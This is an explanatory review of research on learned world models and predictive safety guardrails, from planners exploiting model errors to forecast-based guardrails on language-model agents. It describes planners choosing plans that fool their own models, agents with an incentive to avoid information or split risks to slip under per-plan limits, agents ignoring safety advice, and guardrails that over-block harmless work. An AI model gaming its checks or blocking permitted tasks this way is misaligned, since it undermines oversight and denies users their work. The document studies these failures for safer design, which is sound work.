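Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit real learned models. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a neural network. In one of the paper's illustrations, an image classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks a tabby cat with 99% probability. The paper calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that the plan will reach the goal but the plan fails in the simulator.

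They tested three latent-state world models released by other researchers. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach the place shown in a goal image. The usual planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), starts with 300 random action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted end states are closest to the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeats this for 30 iterations. After every iteration, the researchers ran the planner's current plan from the starting position.

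The cross-entropy method (CEM) search solved 56% of the 148 Wall problems after 11 iterations, but only 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60. During the standard search, the distance between the predicted end state and the goal kept falling, while the real distance rose after iteration 11. The search had found a successful plan for 122 of the problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of these. In every case where the researchers could compare a successful plan with the failed plan that replaced it, the failed plan had the shorter predicted distance to the goal.

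The problem was worse in some of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested than in others. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of these it failed on none.

The team also measured how much the planner's choice depended on model error. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was also present in their real costs at iteration 10, but 44% at iteration 20. By then CEM had probably discarded most of the clearly bad plans, so the real differences among the rest were small and the model's errors mostly determined its choice.

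### Better models on the same tasks

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a flaw in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data was normal because those data had the same flaw. The adversarial plans used overly large actions that worked in the model but not in the simulator.

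After the researchers briefly retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM's final success rate rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of solved problems that it later lost fell from 52% to 5%. The planner and the tasks were the same, so this is good evidence that a better model can prevent model exploitation. The improvement came from removing the particular error that the planner had exploited.

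Lowering the average error had no such effect on another task, TwoRoom. The researchers recalculated some of the network's internal statistics, which cut the model's error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's success rate went from 77% to 76%, and the share of solved problems that it lost rose from 7% to 10%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but such a large cut in error would ideally have reduced the losses.

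### Why the model could not recognise the failures

One remedy is to reject plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for suspiciousness, and measured how often each one was able to pick out the failed plan from a pair in which the other plan succeeded. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example was right 47% and 46% of the time. The best of the other scores based on the model's predictions reached 56% and 63%.

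These scores fail because they are based on a plan's predicted future, and the planner already chose the plan because that future looks like success. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real image would be. The model therefore predicts an ordinary arrival at the goal, with no sign that the real agent will end up on the wrong side of the wall.

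Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, nearly all the actions were already within that range, and the adversarial plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

### The round-trip check

Although the predicted future looks normal, it may not fit the actions that are supposed to produce it. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small network to work backwards. Given two consecutive states, it estimates the actions that lead from one to the other. During the search, they apply it to the states that the world model predicts for each candidate plan, and compare its estimates with the planned actions. If $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$ and $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch, the planner now minimises

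$$\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On Wall, CEM's usual final plans contained movements that were inconsistent with their own predicted states, so they had a large mismatch.

The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. For example, left then right has the same result as right then left. No network can recover the individual actions from the states before and after them, so the check compares only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, the network's estimates explained 96% of the variation in these sums. A network trained to estimate the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

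The round-trip check raised CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 76% and cut the share of solved problems that CEM then lost from 52% to 10%. Success rose from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 56% to 94% on Wall with a different planner and world model. The check added at most about 3% to planning time and required no changes to the world model. On Wall, it did better than stopping the search at its best iteration (56%) or penalising disagreement within an ensemble (61%).

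The check works if the mismatch penalty for the best adversarial plan exceeds that for the best real solution by more than the model's mistaken preference for the adversarial plan, so it doesn't need to recognise every adversarial plan. But the planner now searches for plans that satisfy both networks, and it may find errors they share. When the researchers doubled the search to 60 iterations, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, although on Cube it rose slightly. Where planners seldom lost solved problems without the check, adding it brought no significant benefit, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many solved problems a planner loses before deciding whether to add the check.

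These figures all measure task failure. The agents had no constraint to follow, and ending up on the wrong side of a wall did no harm. Many agents can also recover from a bad plan by observing the result and planning again. When Tian and colleagues allowed a second plan on Wall and stopped each search after ten iterations, CEM solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. A delivery robot can also replan after a wrong turn, but replanning does not undo a collision.

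### Does a wider search cause more violations?

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) counted violations directly. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones, and each run ended at the first violation. The planners used a learned world model and a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard. They ranked any plan predicted to break the safety condition below every plan predicted to meet it. Younger ran two of these planners, CEM and a similar method called MPPI, with 512 action sequences per round and again with 65,536.

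On the easier of two tasks, searching 128 times as many plans raised CEM's violation rate from 18% to 26% and MPPI's from 23% to 24%. On the harder task, the rates changed little. Each rate comes from only 120 runs, so the increase for CEM could be due to chance. Still, the wider search did not make the robot safer, although the robot earned more reward in most of these comparisons.

Most of the violations happened after the planner had found no plan that passed the safety check. Since the robot had no fallback, it carried out the best of the rejected plans. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that the model had predicted would break the safety condition. About one in 2,000 steps with a passing plan was followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with one in 30 with a failing plan.

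The selection argument is about the few violations that came without a warning. Across all the world models that Younger trained for ten-step plans, the two planners together had 11 such violations in 1,440 runs with the narrow search and 20 in 1,440 runs with the wide one. The argument implies an increase like this, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

Younger also varied the safety margin, the distance the robot had to keep from hazards in the model's predictions. This test used a planner that starts from a sampled plan and improves it by constrained optimisation. On the easier task, the share of runs with violations fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of half a metre. On the harder task, it fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres, but rose to 43% at half a metre. With so many obstacles, the planner often found no plan that kept that far away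 from all of them, so the robot had to act on a plan that failed the check.

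## How a risk threshold turns knowledge into permission

Even a model with no errors for the planner to exploit may not reduce violations. When better predictions bring a plan's risk below the threshold, a consequence-checking agent can carry out that plan, which it would have refused before.

### Using up the limit

Suppose the delivery robot wants to overtake a pedestrian and may accept a 1% risk of touching her. (A real limit would be far lower, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) The error in its prediction of her sideways position follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the robot leaves a margin of $m$ metres, it touches her when she is more than $m$ metres closer than predicted, which has a probability of

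$$1-\Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. This is 1% when $m$ is 2.33 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the robot needs a margin of 4.65 metres, and with 0.5 metres it needs 1.16. A wider berth takes longer, so the robot leaves the smallest margin it is allowed. The risk is 1% both times. The better model shortens the robot's detour by about three and a half metres but makes the pedestrian no safer.

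The effect is different if the model's estimate of its own accuracy is wrong. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.5 metres but the true figure is 1 metre, the robot still leaves 1.16 metres, and the risk is about 12%. Correcting this overconfidence would prevent most of the collisions. But if the estimate is 1 metre and the true figure is 0.5, the robot leaves 2.33 metres, and the risk is about one in 600,000. Correcting this underconfidence improves the model's calibration but makes the risk about 6,000 times as high, raising it to 1%.

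The robot uses up its risk limit only if it gains something by going closer to the pedestrian. If passing within two metres saves no time, the robot keeps two metres away, and a better model, whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, brings the risk down to 0.003%. On a narrow pavement, the better model can raise the risk. With 1.2 metres of room, a robot whose predictions have a standard deviation of 2 metres waits behind her and puts her at no risk, while one with the better model overtakes at a risk of 0.8%.

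### When information prevents harm and when it causes it

The same thing happens when the robot can only accept or refuse a plan. Suppose it refuses any plan with more than a 5% risk of contact, and it can take a short cut across a school forecourt where children play on half of all days. At one school, the risk is 2% on quiet days and 10% on busy days. A robot that can't tell the days apart puts the risk at 6% and never takes the short cut. At another school, the risks are 0% and 8%, so the same robot puts the risk at 4% and always takes it. A robot that can tell the days apart takes the short cut at both schools, but only on quiet days.

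| Risk on quiet / busy days | Robot knows which day it is | Short cuts per 100 days | Expected contacts per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 10% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2% / 10% | Yes | 50 | 1 |
| 0% / 8% | No | 100 | 4 |
| 0% / 8% | Yes | 50 | 0 |

Knowledge causes one contact at the first school and prevents four at the second, and the model is perfectly calibrated in all four rows.

A general rule explains the difference. Let $p$ be the calibrated risk of a plan and $\delta$ the risk threshold. The probability that the agent carries out the plan and violates the constraint is

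$$h(p) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \le \delta,\\ 0 & \text{if } p > \delta.\end{cases}$$

New information replaces $p$ with a higher figure in some cases and a lower one in others, and these figures average out to $p$. If the agent would have refused the plan, violations start at zero, so information can only add to them. If it would have accepted the plan, violations start at $p$, and information can only remove some of them by leading the agent to refuse in the worst cases. A better model therefore makes a reckless agent safer, but it can make a timid one more dangerous. (The rule leaves out the risks of whatever the robot does instead, such as going round by the road.)

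### An incentive not to find out

At the second school, the robot can take only half as many short cuts once it learns which days are busy. If its planner counts only fast deliveries, the robot scores higher without that knowledge.

This is odd in ordinary decision theory, where free information never has negative expected value because the agent can always ignore it. But a robot with a risk limit can't ignore what it has learned. Once it knows the children are out, it predicts a risk of 8% and its own check rejects the plan.

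Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found this problem in chance-constrained programming, a branch of optimisation in which a plan must meet its constraints with at least a required probability. He gave an example in which

$$0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI}.$$

EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as a noisy test, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Both were negative, and EVPI was lower.

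The second school gives the same ordering. Suppose the robot has a microphone that picks up the children on half of the busy days and never gives a false alarm. In 100 days the robot hears them on 25 and stays away. The other 75 days include 25 busy ones, so the risk on a silent day is 2.7% and the robot takes the short cut. That makes 75 short cuts, compared with 100 without the microphone and 50 with perfect information. The microphone is therefore worth −25 short cuts and perfect information −50.

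Blau's example started a long debate. Charnes and Cooper (1975) responded the following year. Jagannathan later restated such problems with a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and information no longer had negative value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the restated problem is not equivalent to the original and so does not refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

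One solution is to apply the limit to the robot's whole policy before it observes anything. Always taking the second short cut has a 4% risk at that point, so the robot could keep taking it whatever it later learned, and information would not make it worse off. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) has a related result for agents that judge a policy by the worst of several probability distributions. Free information can have negative value for them if they must act on it, but not if they may follow a policy that ignores it. But a robot that ignored the information would cross the forecourt even on days when it knew the risk was 8%, and few designers would accept that.

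*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes a case in which Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and he may take a 1% risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and not pulling it does no harm. Ronnie should pull the trigger, because the risk is within his limit and many lives may depend on it. But if he looked at the chamber first, he should not pull the trigger whatever he saw, because he would either be certain to kill Amber or frighten her for nothing.

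Ronnie's choice violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if an agent should do the same thing in every possible state, it should do that thing even without knowing which state it is in. Barrington thinks this is reasonable for an agent with absolute duties, because at a 1% risk the duty does not apply but the possible benefit still counts. But an agent with sensors that chooses this way has a reason to leave them switched off.

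A robot's planner determines whether it would act on that reason. A robot that processes its camera images before every plan has no choice about what it learns. A planner that also chooses where to point the camera and predicts how new images will affect its later safety checks could find that looking away leads to faster deliveries. Designers can prevent this by requiring the robot to make a fixed set of observations before each plan. But the company has the same incentive when it decides whether to buy the microphone, and designers can't do much about that.

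### A hundred small risks

A limit on each plan does not limit their total. If the robot takes 100 independent risks of 1%, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A much stricter threshold only postpones the problem. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 takes a one-in-a-million risk of hitting somebody 100 times a day, the fleet hits somebody about once every ten days.

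Philosophers have studied how to apply absolute prohibitions, such as "never punish an innocent person", when the facts are uncertain. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways. The first forbids any act that might break the rule, which rules out nearly everything. The second forbids only acts that are certain to break it, so almost any act is allowed. The third forbids acts whose probability of breaking the rule is above a threshold. This avoids both extremes, but it can permit each of two acts while forbidding doing both.

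Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) illustrates the last point with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting him. You may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but never one who doesn't know what he is doing, and you can't be sure which kind either skier is. For each one, the probability that he is innocent is just under your threshold, so you may shoot him. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so you may not shoot both. If you judge the two shots separately to avoid this result, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that hits them both.

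The delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose it must pass two pedestrians, each pass carries a 0.8% risk, and the limit is 1% per plan. If both passes fall within one five-second plan, the plan's risk is 1.6% and the check rejects it. If the pedestrians stand further apart, the robot makes two plans and the check accepts both, though the total risk is the same. A planner that searches for fast plans that satisfy the check may therefore favour those that postpone some of the risk until after the horizon.

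*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies to Jackson and Smith and suggests basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. The limit would then apply to each person's risk separately, so you could shoot both skiers. This doesn't help somebody who meets the robot every morning, because a risk of 0.8% a day becomes 55% over 100 days. Huemer raises a more serious objection. Suppose the limit is 10% per person, and a soldier can end a just war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each. The rule forbids shooting the man but allows the soldier to destroy a city, because nobody in the cities faces a risk above 10%.

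Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, accepts that the agent should judge each choice separately. He counts shooting both skiers with one bullet as two choices if the agent could also have shot them individually. If the agent can only shoot both or neither, it is one choice and the combined risk counts, which he admits is very counterintuitive. In the simplest cases, he derives a threshold of 50% from the rule that an agent should never choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. He presents this as a minimum requirement. It is far too lax for a robot, so designers still have to choose the number.

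Any rule that ignores small probabilities also depends on what counts as one outcome. A check that limits risk to 1% per half-second step passes a ten-step plan with a 0.9% risk at every step, although the whole plan has a risk of 8.6%. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal instead of sufficiently improbable. Dividing a collision into many precise versions makes each one less probable, but at least one remains as normal as the collision as a whole. To use this rule, the robot would need a ranking of outcomes by normality, which a world model that predicts probabilities doesn't provide.

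### A lifetime risk budget

The designers can limit the accumulated risk by giving the robot a risk budget for its working life and subtracting the predicted risk of each plan it carries out. If these predictions are calibrated, the expected number of violations equals the sum of the predicted risks, so it stays within the budget however much the model improves. A better model then lets the robot make more deliveries for the same total risk.

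A smaller limit on each pass can add little time. To keep the total risk of 100 passes at 1%, the robot can take a risk of 0.01% on each. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, this requires a margin of 1.86 metres instead of the 1.16 metres needed for a 1% risk on each. But this calculation holds only if extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. To confirm with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 0.01%, the designers would need about 30,000 passes without contact. The predictions also have to be calibrated for the plans the robot chooses, and its search tends to favour plans whose risk the model underestimates.

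Huemer objects that limiting the total risk of a series of acts leads to absurd results in criminal justice. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk, the combined risk over millions of trials will almost certainly exceed the limit. If each jury counts the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof has to rise with every trial. If each jury counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent may need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%.

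Tarsney makes a similar point about an agent who takes a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten others, and does this 1,000 times. She is about 99.996% likely to kill at least one person. He finds it implausible that she may not take a risk that somebody else may take, simply because she has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget". Barrington nevertheless suggests a rule close to such a budget, which becomes stricter as the agent takes more risks, so that nobody can split a forbidden act into many permitted ones.

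The objection about fairness between agents is weaker for robots because one operator is responsible for the whole fleet and can give it a shared risk budget. Unlike a threshold for each plan, a shared budget also limits the total risk when the operator sends out more robots. But when the budget ran out, the robots would have to stop even if the next delivery were urgent medicine and almost free of risk, and the operator would be under pressure to raise the budget.

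### Worst-case margins

Control engineers often avoid probabilities and require a plan to be safe for every error within a fixed bound. Suppose the designers assume that pedestrians move at no more than 1.5 metres per second. Over the next two seconds, the woman with the pushchair could be anywhere within three metres of where she is now, so the robot must stay clear of that whole area. It must also end every plan in a state from which it can stop safely under the same assumption.

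In robust learning-based control, the controller uses this fixed bound to decide which plans are allowed and a learned model to choose the best of them. As the robot learns where people usually walk and which streets are crowded, it arrives sooner. If the learned model is badly wrong, the robot is late, but it remains safe as long as the bound is correct. Learning therefore improves performance but not safety. The claim that a better model doesn't lead to more violations is true in this design, but only because the number of violations stays at zero.

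This guarantee depends on the bound. A child can run at four metres per second, and a robot that allowed for this everywhere would have to stay eight metres from every pedestrian, which is impossible on a busy pavement. If the bound is set lower, the robot can hit a running child even when the learned model correctly predicted her path, because the safety check doesn't use that prediction. Designers could also let the learned model reject plans that pass the check, but never approve plans that fail it. The model's knowledge could then prevent accidents without permitting any new plans, provided the robot has a safe alternative whenever the model rejects one.

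### A penalty in place of a limit

Huemer prefers to give each violation a large but finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts as $W$ against an act, a violation with probability $p$ counts as $pW$. Small risks then add up, so it makes no difference how the agent divides its plans.

A penalty also changes what the robot does with better predictions. Suppose a collision costs as much as 75 metres of extra margin. (This is absurdly cheap, but it matches the 1% limit in the first example.) The robot chooses the margin $m$ that minimises

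$$m + 75\,\big(1-\Phi(m/\sigma)\big).$$

With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the best margin is again 4.65 metres and the risk is 1%. With 0.5 metres, the best margin is 1.43 metres and the risk is 0.2%. When predictions are precise, a little extra distance removes a lot of risk, so it is worth the extra time. Better predictions now save the robot time and also make the pedestrian safer, whereas under the limit they only saved time.

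The penalty also removes the robot's incentive to stay ignorant of the risk. Suppose each short cut adds one point and each contact subtracts 20. The robot then takes a short cut whenever the risk is below 5%, as before, so the contacts in the table are the same. At the second school, it scores 20 without knowledge (100 short cuts minus 80 points for four expected contacts) and 50 with it. Knowledge now raises the score because the score includes the contacts that it prevents. At the first school, knowledge still raises the number of contacts from zero to one, so a penalty doesn't guarantee that knowledge reduces violations either.

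The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a ceiling on the value of benefits as a reply to the usual objection that large enough benefits can outweigh any penalty. Suppose saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and the penalty for killing an innocent person is 1,000. Then no number of lives can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. For the robot to refuse every risk above one in a million, the penalty for a collision would have to be a million times the most that a delivery could be worth.

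Barrington has a different reason to keep a hard limit. If an AI system concludes that killing millions of people would produce the best outcome, the system is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. A penalty gives no protection in that case, because the system weighing it has the wrong goals.

His own rule combines a limit with a penalty. The agent rounds each act's expected violation of duty to the nearest multiple of some number, so that small enough risks become zero. It compares acts by these rounded values first and breaks ties by expected value, which includes the harm a violation would do. A robot following this rule would refuse any plan with a risk well above its limit if it had a safer one, but it would still count the remaining risk against the plans it allowed. In the overtaking example, with a limit of 1% and a collision penalty of 75 metres, the better model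 would still reduce the risk to 0.2%.

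## Experiments with predictive guardrails on language-model agents

The delivery robot can't carry out a plan that fails its check, because ordinary program code connects the check to the motors. Many agents built on language models instead receive the forecast as a paragraph of text, which they read before deciding what to do next. They can ignore or misread it, so even a correct forecast may not prevent a violation. Researchers have tested predictive guardrails on agents that handle files, emails and websites, and in one experiment they replaced the forecast with the real outcome.

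### A language model as the world model

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a software project running, and the project needs a different version of the programming language Python. The agent could install that version separately, but it replaces the one that the operating system uses. The project now runs, but other critical services relied on the old version, and the user may have to reinstall the whole system. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent heading for this mistake. It argues that a guardrail that judges only the present action would probably allow the change because it looks like a harmless upgrade.

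SafePred uses a large language model to forecast such consequences. Before the agent acts, the system gives this model a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a list of safety rules, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. The model then does three things in a single reply:

1. It predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can undo.
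2. It lists the safety rules that the action would break and explains why. The system turns this into a risk score.
3. If the action would break a rule, it suggests a safer way to do the task.

If the score is at or below the risk threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it reads the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which is checked the same way.

SafePred resembles the consequence-checking loop, but its model describes long-term effects directly instead of simulating the future step by step, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations of a changing screen unreliable. In their tests, the agent proposed only one action at a time, so it had less opportunity to exploit the model than a planner that compares thousands of plans.

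In one run, the agent was about to type a made-up password into a command that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password could later appear in logs or scripts. After reading the guidance, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to enter the password.

### Safer runs and more finished tasks

Chen and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP contains web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that judges actions without forecasting their consequences. Both guardrails used the language model Qwen3-Max.

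| Guardrail | Desktop: followed the rules | Desktop: finished the task | Web: followed the rules | Web: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On the web tasks, most of the safety gain came from having a guardrail at all, and SafePred added about five percentage points. It also helped the agent finish more tasks, partly because its guidance got the agent out of repetitive loops.

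The evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason for forecasting, is weaker. Of the 100 desktop tasks, 44 carried a long-term risk. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 when given a general instruction to be careful, but it finished only one of the tasks.

The team also tested six language models as the predictor while keeping the agent the same. The agent followed the rules in 99% of the desktop tasks with Qwen3-Max and in 98% with one other model, but in only 92% to 94% with the remaining four. This supports the claim that a better world model makes the agent safer, but a stronger language model is probably also better at applying the rules and suggesting alternatives, so more accurate forecasts may explain only part of the difference. Some of the weaker models mistook reasonable exploration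 for a serious risk and blocked it.

SafePred had an advantage because its safety rules came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they reflected what was being tested. On the desktop tasks, SafePred also made the agent use 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and raised the average time from 79 to 233 seconds.

### Other ways to use a forecast

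In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to write a forecast of the rest of an agent's run and then judge whether the run was safe. With this guardrail, an average of 7.1% of attacks or other unsafe tasks ended in a violation across four benchmarks, compared with 39.7% without a guardrail and an average of 23.0% across six other defences. On the benchmark that also measured harmless tasks, the agent finished as many with the guardrail as without it.

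They then varied the forecast on three of the benchmarks. The violation rate was 12.3% when the model judged without a forecast, 7.2% with its own forecast and 5.2% with a summary of what really happened next. This is good evidence for the claim, because the judge stayed the same and only its information about the future improved.

Training the forecasts only to resemble the true future made the guardrail worse. A forecast can be accurate about most of what happens and still omit the fact that matters for safety. The violation rate rose to 14.5%, twice that of the version whose training also rewarded forecasts for leading to correct judgements. The agent also finished only about half as many harmless tasks.

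*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network as the world model instead of a language model. The network keeps a compact summary of the run, updates it at each step and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From this prediction it estimates the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the run is moving towards harm. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. On one security benchmark, the guardrail flagged 77% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. Without the part of the world model that carries information from step to step, the guardrail was less selective, flagging every unsafe run but also 74% of the safe ones.

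Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, and it did much worse than in its developers' tests. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, it flagged 37% of unsafe runs and 44% of safe ones, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor and had trained their own system on SafetyDrift, so their comparison of the two systems may be unfair. Still, the result casts doubt on whether SafePred's high scores carry over to other settings.

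A guardrail can also use a forecast to limit the agent's next choices. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state that a tool call would lead to and removes any tools that could cause harm in that state. For example, an agent with administrator access might switch off a firewall to get a connection working. If the tool for doing this has been removed, the agent can instead open the one port it needs. The system also blocks the current call if it predicts that the resulting state would be unsafe.

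### Optional advice and enforced checks

Most of these tests measure whether the complete system works. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* varies how much influence the forecast has over the agent. In one condition, the agent works without an external forecast. In another, it can request a forecast but may ignore it. In the last, the guardrail checks each eligible action and blocks those it predicts are too risky, and the agent must then propose another action. By default, the same language model serves as both agent and predictor.

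The researchers tested four agents on office and household tasks. The office tasks come from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows with rules about tools, records and confidential information. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, so it is not the percentage of runs without violations. The household tasks, such as cooking and cleaning, come from a simulation called IS-Bench. For these, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

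| Agent | Office safety score: no forecast / advice / enforced check | Safe household successes: no forecast / advice / enforced check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

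The enforced check raised all four agents' office safety scores by 3 to 10 points. Task completion fell by eight points for GLM, five for Terra and about one for Qwen, and hardly changed for Gemini. In the household, the check clearly helped only Gemini. GLM had fewer safe successes with it, and the other two agents changed little.

Optional advice was less useful. Two agents' office scores rose slightly and two fell. The agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of office runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but these changes seldom turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

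Some of the differences are probably noise. In the household, Terra's rate of safe successes was 5.5 percentage points lower when advice was available, even though Terra never asked for a forecast. The drop was therefore due either to chance or to the mere offer of advice. In the office, three separate tests of Qwen without a guardrail gave scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a difference of two points there could easily be noise.

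Two of those three tests were baselines for a comparison in which Qwen remained the agent but another model made the forecasts. The enforced check raised the safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini as the predictor and by 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked itself. The independent predictors helped less, although Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of safe world models that a model's evaluation of a system is more useful if the two are sufficiently independent.

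Enforced checks also increased token use, because the agent had to revise blocked actions and the guardrail had to check the revisions. Runs used on average 6.3 times as many tokens in the office and 3.2 times as many in the household.

### Replacing the forecast with the real outcome

The same researchers came close to testing the claim directly. They kept the enforced check on the office tasks but replaced the learned forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the agent's digital environment. The guardrail compared that result with the safety rules before allowing the action in the real environment. This amounts to a perfect world model for the immediate effects of one action.

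They also tested an inverted forecast, in which the guardrail allowed actions the predictor classified as risky and blocked those it classified as safe.

| Source of the guardrail's verdict | Qwen: safety / completion | Gemini: safety / completion | GLM: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Learned forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
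| Execution in a sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |

Replacing the learned forecast with a sandbox, which gives perfect knowledge of an action's immediate result, did not reduce violations by Qwen or GLM. But Gemini's safety score rose by ten points, and it completed slightly more of its tasks. The evidence from this benchmark is mixed, and reporting only Qwen's result would understate the support for the claim that a better world model makes an agent safer.

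One explanation for the lack of improvement is that the sandbox tests only one action. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. A sandbox would correctly show that the first two steps leak nothing. Replacing the learned forecast with the sandbox result made the information about immediate effects certain, but removed the forecast's guess about later risks. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, true information about the rest of the run did reduce violations.

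There are other possible explanations. The sandbox's safety checks may not have covered everything the benchmark penalised, and the agent may have responded badly to correct feedback. The results don't show which of these mattered most. The experiments covered only three agents and one benchmark, so they can't show how often a perfect short-term model would help elsewhere.

### Caution without foresight

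All three agents had higher safety scores with inverted forecasts than with normal ones, but they completed hardly any tasks. This is probably because most actions in an office task are harmless, so a guardrail that reverses correct verdicts blocks most of them. For example, an agent may have to collect figures, write a report and publish it, with the danger that the published version contains people's names. If the guardrail blocks the agent from opening the figures, it also prevents that harm, because the agent never has a report to publish.

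A safety score alone can't show whether a guardrail predicts harm or simply blocks a lot. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, five of them harmful. A guardrail that blocks 80% of actions at random lets through, on average, one harmful action and 19 harmless ones. A guardrail with good forecasts might allow the same number of violations but let through 90 harmless actions.

Looking at safety and task completion together can help separate the effect of prediction from that of extra caution. The learned forecast raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points and lowered its task completion by only about one point, which is hard to explain by caution alone. GLM's safety score rose by 10 points, but its completion fell by more than eight, so extra caution could account for more of its gain. With the sandbox, Gemini's safety score was 13 points higher than with no guardrail, and its completion did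 not fall.

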